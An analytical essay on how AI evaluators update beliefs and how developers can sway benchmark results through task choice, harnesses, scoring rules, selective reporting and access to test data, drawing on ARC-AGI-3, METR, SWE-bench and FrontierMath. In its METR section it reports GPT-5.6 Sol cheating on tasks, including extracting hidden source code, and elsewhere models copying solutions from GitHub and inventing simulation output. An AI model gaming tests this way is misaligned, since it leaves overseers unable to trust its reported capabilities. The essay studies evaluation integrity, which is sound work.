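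A set of probabilities can be coherent at one moment and still change in the wrong way when evidence arrives. Researchers can check for this without knowing the right answers, because a rational agent's expected posterior equals its prior. If they collect many of an evaluator's beliefs before and after it considers some evidence, the starting beliefs shouldn't predict the direction of the changes. The test fits a straight line,

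*b*₁ − *b*₀ = *α* + *M* × *b*₀ + error,

where *b*₀ is the belief before and *b*₁ the belief after. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the slope *M* as their measure. The name comes from the statistical term for a sequence whose expected next value is its current one. A slope of zero is what a rational agent would show. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls entrenchment. With *M* = 0.1 and *α* = −0.05, for example, a belief of 0.8 would rise to 0.83 and a belief of 0.2 would fall to 0.17. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to retreat from where they started, a sign of over-reaction to new evidence.

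The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events, assessed contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided, as a conference chair, whether to accept a scientific paper. The last task is itself an evaluation. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and assigned a belief between 0 and 1 to every step.

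When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step in forecasting, 0.086 in paper decisions and 0.103 on the contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average slope, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero. He and colleagues link larger slopes to less accurate predictions in forecasting, but they concede that they did not show this for paper decisions.

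The test can miss the error that a developer would most like to cause. If an evaluator raised every belief by 0.2 after any developer's presentation, the constant *α* would absorb the increase and the slope would be zero.

A positive slope doesn't always mean bias either. A model's initial estimates may be too cautious, so that claims it rates at 60% turn out true 80% of the time. Good evidence will then tend to push its higher estimates up and its lower ones down, so sound updating will produce a positive slope and look like entrenchment.

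### Why measurement noise produces a negative slope

Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs exactly. GPT-4o's readings in the *Martingale Score* study had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other models and two people, so they certainly contained some error. Suppose an evaluator's true belief stays at 0.5, but the first reading is 0.6. The next reading will probably be closer to 0.5, so the belief will seem to have fallen. Likewise, a reading that is too low will tend to be followed by an apparent rise. Across many readings, this produces a negative slope even though no belief has changed.

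The size of the effect follows from the variances. If true beliefs have variance *V* across questions and each reading adds independent noise with variance *σ*², a rational agent's measured slope tends towards

−*σ*² / (*V* + *σ*²).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, so a perfectly rational evaluator would appear to over-react strongly.

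Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive this bias and correct it with a third reading, taken one step earlier. Their corrected slope is

Cov(*b*₁ − *b*₀, *b*₋₁) / Cov(*b*₀, *b*₋₁),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and *b*₋₁ is the earlier reading. That reading still carries information about the true belief at the next step, but its noise is unrelated to the noise in the two later readings, so the noise terms drop out on average. The researchers tried the correction on a simulated Bayesian agent with added noise. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, and the corrected one was +0.002, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction requires errors that average zero and don't carry over from one reading to the next. It would fail if the model that reads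 the beliefs kept making the same mistake.

This kind of noise pushes slopes down, so it can't explain the uncorrected positive slopes that He and colleagues found. If anything, they may have understated the entrenchment.

Akke and colleagues found the opposite for models that receive new data. They had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose successive batches of experiments in chemistry and protein design. Another model read the five models' reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each option of being in the best candidate. Even after the correction, the slope was negative at every step, whether the prompt named the chemicals, replaced the names with generic labels or removed the chemistry. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones.

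The researchers suggest that models become more fixed in their views when they reason from extensive prior knowledge without new data, and over-react when they receive a few noisy results. An evaluator reading a developer's test report is closer to the second situation, although choosing experiments is a different task from judging safety.

### How far the evidence should move a belief

The martingale test detects predictable changes in belief, but it doesn't compare a change with the size that the evidence warrants. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, make that comparison. For two competing claims *c*₁ and *c*₂ and a piece of evidence *x*, Bayes' rule says that the log odds should change by the log likelihood ratio:

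expected change = log [P(*x* | *c*₁) / P(*x* | *c*₂)]

observed change = log [P(*c*₁ | *x*) / P(*c*₂ | *x*)] − log [P(*c*₁) / P(*c*₂)].

All these probabilities come from the language model, so the test checks whether they are consistent with each other. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation history. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with almost 15 billion parameters. Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a strong positive correlation with model size.

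Beliefs can move too little even when the correlation is high. If every change were half as large as it should be, the correlation would still be perfect. The observed changes were too small in every model, and even the best model's were only about 0.48 times the expected size. At that rate, a test result that should raise a belief from 30% to 50% would raise it only to about 39%.

These models were only pre-trained, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the figures are weak evidence about today's judges. Imran and colleagues also suspect that part of the shortfall arose because their evidence texts were so improbable compared with the claims.

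### What a developer gains from faulty updating

Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang's *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) extends Bayesian persuasion to receivers who make systematic mistakes, so that their belief after a test result is a distorted version of the correct posterior. If the distortion depends only on that posterior and the prior, the sender can use the same graphical method as with a Bayesian receiver, except that the receiver approves once the correct posterior is high enough for its distorted version to reach the threshold.

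In the running example, this kind of mistake can help either side. Suppose an evaluator moves only half as far from its prior as it should. To reach 50% from 30%, it needs a result that justifies a belief of 70%, so the developer has to choose a stricter test. An evaluator that moves one and a half times as far as it should will approve after a result that justifies a belief of only 43%.

| Evaluator | Correct posterior needed for approval | Highest approval rate | Correct verdicts under the developer's best test |
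|---|---|---|---|
| Moves half as far as it should | 0.70 | 43% | 87% |
| Updates correctly | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| Moves one and a half times as far | 0.43 | 69% | 61% |

The over-reacting evaluator does worse than if it had rejected everything, while the under-reacting one does better than the rational one because its reluctance to update works like a commitment to a higher standard. This helps only because the evaluator starts out inclined to reject. If its prior favoured approval, the same reluctance would make it slow to respond to a failed test.

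### Training that changes the prior

Retraining a judge model can change its average belief, whereas no choice of test can change a rational evaluator's average belief. If a supplier's update raised the judge's prior from 30% to 50%, the judge would approve every model without a test. Small shifts can matter too, because the developer's best test leaves no margin for a lower prior. An update that lowered the prior from 30% to 28% would cut the approval rate from 60% to zero, even though the tested model and the test stayed the same.

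Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, provide indirect evidence that training can change beliefs in this way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The model received no new evidence, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. Instead, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given independently beforehand removed most of the drift.

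The drift made the model less accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, it got 78% right when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers took its answers from the repeated procedure without those earlier answers.

Kim and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and another small model, OLMo-3-7B, to make their first probabilities match their later ones, and the drift shrank considerably. In the versions of Llama that saw five earlier answers, accuracy on the common-sense questions was 78% before this training and 77% after it. The calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.20 to 0.07. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the beliefs differently in the two cases, but it suggests that a relying party who checks only a judge's accuracy after an update could miss a large change in its confidence. The training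 aimed at coherence on quiz questions, and the researchers did not study judge models or commercial suppliers' updates.

### Evidence that an interested party picked

An evaluator can do every calculation correctly and still reach a bad verdict if a developer supplies the numbers. Suppose a developer reports that its test passes every safe model and 20% of unsafe ones, but the test actually passes everything. An evaluator that believes the report works out its posterior after a pass as

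0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68.

The evaluator approves every model and is right 30% of the time, whereas it would be right 70% of the time if it rejected them all. Its average belief has risen from 0.30 to 0.68, which couldn't happen if it knew the test's true error rates. De Clippel and Zhang's method doesn't cover this mistake, because the evaluator's belief depends on a false description of the test as well as on the correct posterior.

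The evaluator could eventually notice the problem. It expects 44% of models to pass, so if the report were true and the models were unrelated, the chance of ten passes in a row would be about 1 in 3,700. A developer that submits only one or two models doesn't produce enough results to reveal the problem this way.

Selective reporting causes similar harm even when the stated error rates are true. Suppose the developer's best test passes an unsafe model 3/7 of the time, and the developer runs it five times on each model but shows the evaluator only a pass. An unsafe model will pass at least once 94% of the time. An evaluator that assumes the test was run once will approve about 96 out of 100 models, and only 34% of those approvals will be correct.

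It is less clear how often real evaluators fail to discount. Cheng and You's experiments, in which language models argue for a claim to another model, provide only indirect evidence. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, made a small model much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of audience models. Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts, and their ratings indicate that the audience model generally changed its beliefs in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

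Neither finding is conclusive, because a sender may be more persuasive by offering better information or by exploiting credulity. A better test would be to show an evaluator the same evidence twice, once with the sender's interest and selection method disclosed and once without.

### Stated beliefs and verdicts

Some relying parties read an evaluator's stated probability, while others read only its verdict. If the verdicts don't match the stated probabilities, the calculation of how much a developer can influence the result has to use the threshold at which the evaluator actually approves. Suppose an evaluator says it requires 50% confidence but approves at 40%. The developer can then win approval 75% of the time, and the evaluator is right only 55% of the time.

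Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found gaps of this kind in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a repeated two-player game, a simplified form of poker, and a word game in which one player is an impostor. The researchers trained simple statistical models, called probes, to infer hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the language models' internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the language models' answers to direct questions on four of the five hidden facts. Acting optimally on the beliefs the probes recovered would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

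A probe learns from the correct answers, so it may extract information that the model never uses. To check that the probes weren't solving the games themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained similar predictors on the visible facts of the two-player game. These predictors performed nearly as well as the probes only at estimating an opponent's fixed strategy. This result makes it more likely that the models had worked out something they neither reported nor acted on, but the 95% figure still depends on treating the decoded information as a belief.

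Other evidence points to closer agreement between models' reasoning and their choices. In Akke and colleagues' laboratory-design tasks, the beliefs read from the models' reasoning correlated at 0.76 with those implied by their choices. But although the models stated an intention to explore in 92% of their reasoning records, the strength of that intention didn't predict how novel their chosen experiments were. The researchers attribute this to a lack of ability, since giving the models a statistical tool strengthened the link. A judge model's sincere statement that it will apply a strict standard may likewise be a poor guide to its verdicts.

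### Language models that do follow Bayes' rule

A reasonable objection is that language models can closely approximate Bayesian inference, so the rational case may describe a good judge model well enough. In work cited by He and colleagues, models that started with a biased prior still updated correctly after seeing many coin flips. Filbry and colleagues give stronger evidence. Besides looking for Dutch books, they had models identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments and compared the models' beliefs with the exact Bayesian answer.

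Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ended up giving the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, recent models computed the posterior almost exactly, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified what it needed to do but made up the simulation's output. When it could run code, it performed as well as the Bayesian agent.

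This evidence largely removes the worry that capable models can't do the arithmetic. It does much less to remove the worry about influence, because the researchers gave the models the prior and the exact probability of every experimental result. An evaluator of a new AI system rarely has either, and may have to rely on the developer's account of the test. The evaluator in the misjudged-test example applied Bayes' rule perfectly and was still right only 30% of the time. An evaluator that reasons well is therefore safest when someone without a stake in the result supplies its prior and the test's error rates.

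Human evaluators have these problems too. Akke and colleagues describe experiments with playing cards in which people changed their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, as language models also did. If human evaluators of AI systems behave the same way, a developer might do better with several weakly informative tests than with one decisive test. People who judge the same material can also disagree. When two committees independently decided which papers to accept for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, their decisions correlated at only 0.58.

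## Influence through the choice of tests, test software and reported scores

Developers and other outside parties may choose the tasks, the harness, the scoring rule or the results that reach the public. These choices give developers less precise control than they have in the theory of Bayesian persuasion, where a developer picks a test's error rates directly. An expert could often defend several of the options, so a single choice rarely proves influence. Influence depends on whether the party would have chosen differently if it had wanted the opposite result.

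### Which tasks

Changing the set of tasks can reverse a ranking. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for eleven systems, each a model with its harness, on 642 programming tasks, and separate scores for a "Hard" set of 51. Four of the systems show this reversal.

| Model | Harness | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
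| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 1.7 points on the full set but loses to it by 29.4 points on the hard tasks. The 1.7-point gap is about 11 tasks and the margins of error overlap, so the two are roughly level on the full set. Each system used the same harness on both sets, so only the choice of tasks changed. The harness may still have contributed to the change in ranking, since the two models that do better on the hard tasks both ran in their developers' own harnesses.

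Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of tests can change which model ranks first. They ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Six different models came first, and nearly 60 of the combinations gave different rankings of the top three. In fields with no agreed benchmark, such as recommender systems, researchers could pick tests that suited their own methods, which the paper calls "rigging the lottery".

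Newer models show the same effect. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted about 54,000 English and Korean test items into categories and found that model rankings varied substantially by category and by the mix of items. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on some summarisation datasets and 27th on others.

Some rankings are more stable. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) ranked seven models in each of six programming languages, and the same two came top every time, though the order below them changed. *Benchmark^2* (2026) kept only 35% of the items in a group of benchmarks, selecting them for quality. The new ranking agreed with the old one at a Kendall's tau of 0.93, so roughly 96 of every 100 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Someone who wants to change a ranking will probably find it easiest among models with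 similar scores.

Choosing tasks by looking at models' answers can change scores much more. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) imagine two models, A and B, that each solve half of all tasks. A test made only of tasks that A solves and B fails would give A 100% and B 0%. They see a milder version in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose organisers kept only questions that five particular models got wrong. This penalises those five and gives any new model an advantage. Such a filter is useful because questions that every model can answer don't separate strong models. But a developer that helps choose the models used for filtering could gain an advantage by leaving its own model out.

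Evaluators can legitimately choose tasks to suit the decision that the result is meant to inform. A company that writes JavaScript should test on JavaScript, even if that changes which model wins. The choice becomes influence when an interested party picks tasks because of which model wins on them. Choosing tasks before anyone has seen scores helps prevent this, though a developer usually knows its model's strengths in advance.

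### Which harness

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This test is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goals by playing. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

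The two harnesses differ in what the model retains. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. Memory affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. Each headline figure is the best result from six reasoning settings, and the best setting differed between the harnesses. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter.

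ARC Prize now reports both scores, which it treats as measures of different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so its scores can be used to compare models. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from the record once it grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products. In OpenAI's view, the official harness therefore measures a handicapped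 version of the model that few customers would use.

A shared harness is not necessarily neutral, since the same interface can suit one developer's models better than another's. Still, a score from one developer's preferred harness isn't comparable with a rival's score from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. TNW adds that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra's near-perfect score may be weak evidence of its lead over other models.

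The influence here comes mainly from the choice of headline score. OpenAI put 99.9% at the start of its launch post, whereas a party that wanted Astra to look weak could have quoted 62.7%. Under the reversal test, that choice makes a difference of 37.2 points, even though both scores are accurate and the settings behind the higher one have a sound technical purpose. The launch post also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Like the 99.9% score, that figure comes from the Provider Adapter.

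Harness effects vary widely between studies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gap of 34 points between two harnesses for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly 48 for o4-mini. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports smaller gaps on a coding benchmark, of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, citing the research organisation Epoch AI. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of only 0 to 8 points, most of which could be chance, but tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. A developer could therefore pick a harness that makes its model look cheaper to run without changing its success rate much.

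More tasks won't necessarily fix the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how far each ranking would persist under similar conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

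*V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(match)/*n*),

where *V*(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *V*(match) is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better, and *n* is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four.

The choice of harness is legitimate when it fits the claim being made. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses one simple harness for every model to compare them. A developer can reasonably use its own harness to show what its product does. The developer exerts influence over the results if it tunes the harness for its own model, runs a rival's model in a generic one, and presents the gap as a difference between the models.

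### Which scoring rule

In June, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, and the estimate depended on how METR chose to score those attempts. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

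| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so counting the cheating as success would move it far ahead. The article also says METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The two larger estimates are therefore well beyond the length of those tasks. METR regards none of the three estimates as robust.

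Each rule has a reasonable use. Counting cheating as failure suits an employer who wants the work done as specified. Someone worried about what a model could achieve by breaking rules might count it as success. Discarding the attempts can make a model look better, even though it seems neutral. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, discarding those attempts removes likely failures. It also left no data for several informative long tasks.

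None of this shows outside influence. METR applied its standard rule and published the alternatives. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But the figures show how much an interested party could gain by choosing the scoring rule after seeing the runs. A developer that wanted to impress customers would prefer 270 hours, and one that wanted to stay below a safety threshold would prefer 11.3 hours. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes them may shift the estimate before scoring begins.

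The rule for counting missing problems also affects a score. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 334 of those 477, its score would be 70.0% with the missing problems left out and 66.8% with them counted as failures. Leaving them out is reasonable if the model had nothing to do with why they didn't run. But a developer would be influencing the result if it left out missing problems only when that raised its score.

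### Which results are published

Even when everyone agrees on the tasks, harness and scoring rule, a developer can run the evaluation repeatedly and publish the best result. Suppose a test is useless because good and bad models both pass it 10% of the time. The chance of at least one pass in *n* independent runs is

1 − 0.9*ⁿ*,

which is 88% for 20 runs.

Selection also inflates numerical scores. If a developer tests several equally good variants of a model, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will usually be too high even though the scores are right on average.

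| Runs or variants | Chance of at least one pass on the useless test | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.87 |

Reporting only the best-scoring of several variants inflates the score more on a smaller test. If each variant has an 80% chance of solving any item, its score on a 500-item test has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and the best of ten variants will score about 2.8 points too high on average. On a 50-item test, the excess is nearly 9 points.

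Variants usually differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If true scores and noise are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten variants will score about 2.2 points above average, and half of that lead should remain on a new test. Developers have good reason to try many variants and release the best. They influence the reported result when they publish the score used to select the winner instead of one from a new test. Private testing on the public leaderboard Arena raises the same issue.

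*GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can also choose among benchmarks, publishing the results on which their models do well and leaving weaker ones undisclosed. This is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know which benchmarks a developer ran. Leaving out a result is legitimate if the test was broken or irrelevant, provided the developer would also have left out a good score from it.

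Astra's launch let outsiders see some of these choices. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five published metrics after the launch post appeared. It changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. A draft for journalists had given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning. The published post gave 99.9%, which matches the result two reasoning settings lower.

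People who study evaluation disagree about what these edits mean. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a score. Most of the edits favoured OpenAI, but two raised Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. Without a record of every run, outsiders can't tell from the edits alone whether OpenAI was selecting results or correcting them.

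### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

A developer can also stop reporting a benchmark altogether. OpenAI did this twice in 2026, each time after an audit that found real faults.

The first audit concerned SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real software problem and pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious faults. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

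OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks.

The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass those tasks without prior knowledge, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, close to the 80.9% that the best models had reached. That supports OpenAI's decision. But the audit was much better at finding faults that lowered o3's score than faults that raised it, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those that o3 failed. Tests weak enough to accept wrong solutions would rarely be among them, since o3 would tend to pass such tests.

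OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken, a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty. This audit looked both for tests that reject correct solutions and for weak tests that let incomplete ones pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault.

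Other organisations' work makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the problem. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The response from Scale AI is more persuasive, because the company released the benchmark and had an interest in defending it. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work there, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Many of the repairs fixed only the grading software, so this does not mean that two thirds of the tasks were unusable, but they discarded 89. They also found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss equal to almost 16 points on the whole benchmark.

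Scale AI and OpenAI agreed about the benchmark's faults but chose different remedies. Scale AI repaired the benchmark. It gave each rewritten instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the change only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. OpenAI called for new benchmarks and said it would keep investing in privately written ones, such as its own GDPval. Private tasks reduce contamination, but a developer that replaces a public benchmark with its own gains control over the tasks and the scoring.

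The audits don't show whether OpenAI would have examined a benchmark as closely if it had favored OpenAI's models. The ranking on the repaired version doesn't settle this, because OpenAI withdrew its support before either that version or GPT-6 Astra came out. Claude Opus 5 leads that ranking with 99.4%, and Astra is fourth with 96.9%. A better check would be whether OpenAI audits the benchmarks on which its models come first, using tasks that they pass as well as tasks that they fail.

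## Influence through ownership of and access to test data

Several organisations often share control of a benchmark's items. One may pay for the test data, another may own it, and others may see it, train on it or decide which answers count as correct. Each role lets an organisation influence the score in a different way.

A funder can influence a test's subject, difficulty and timing without seeing any of the test items. The owner of the items decides who else may see them, and can withhold them from a rival or from a researcher who wants to check them for mistakes. A developer that can see the items can run its models on them as often as it likes, use the scores to choose between versions, and learn which skills to train. Whoever controls the answer key can change every model's score by changing which answers count as correct.

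Training on the items has the most direct effect. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems by its own ability and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, chosen at random. Its score will be

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*).

A model that can solve only 2% of the problems would score 25% if it had memorised a little under a quarter of the answers. Such contamination often happens by accident, because developers train on much of the internet, where people post test questions. It counts as influence only when an interested party arranges it or deliberately lets it happen.

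### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI produced with the help of professional mathematicians. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and said that leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). A new version of Epoch AI's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

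In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. Epoch AI then disclosed the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

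Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as its partner. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI didn't do so consistently. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the contract also barred it from revealing that OpenAI could see much of the data. The December acknowledgement didn't mention this access, so for about a month after o3's score appeared, readers had good reason to think that no developer had seen the problems.

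Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One of the mathematicians answered that even a written promise would offer little reassurance, since it would be hard to check. The holdout, the set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, was meant to provide that check, since a model that had memorised solutions should do much worse on those problems. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said in January that the holdout was still in development. He believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself.

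An OpenAI employee said that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or on any data aimed at it, according to a timeline of the employee's statements by the forum user bruce. The employee also said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it fixed o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after it chose the final version of the model.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paid for the problems and owned them | Epoch AI's own statement |
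| OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions | Epoch AI's own statement |
| OpenAI agreed not to train on them | Epoch AI's account of a verbal agreement |
| OpenAI did not train on them | An OpenAI employee's word |
| OpenAI used them to guide o3's development | A second-hand report in the LessWrong post, which the employee denied |
| Epoch AI had verified the 25% score on a holdout | False in January 2025, when the holdout was unfinished |

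Several commenters on the LessWrong post worried more about frequent testing than about training on the benchmark. A developer with the full benchmark can test many small experimental models on it and keep whichever methods raise the score. This could guide months of research without any of the problems entering the training data, and an agreement not to train on them wouldn't clearly forbid it.

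Choosing between finished versions of o3 could not have produced much of its lead of about 23 points over earlier models. Picking the best of ten equally good versions on 300 problems would have added about 4 points by luck. Computing power probably mattered more. The version of o3 that OpenAI released later in 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, but it ran with less computing power than the version OpenAI had announced, so the lower score is poor evidence of memorisation.

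Later models provide a better check because the holdout existed by then. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a harder group added later, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld problems. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Five of these were in the holdout, compared with about three expected by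 chance.

This is evidence against large-scale memorisation by GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, but not against a moderate advantage. With only 53 problems in the Tier 1–3 holdout, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about ±15 points. OpenAI also has the statements of those problems and lacks only the solutions. A developer with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them, or train on similar problems, which would raise its scores on the holdout as well as on the rest. The Tier 4 holdout is a stricter test because OpenAI lacks the statements too, but its 20 problems are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. These results provide no evidence about o3.

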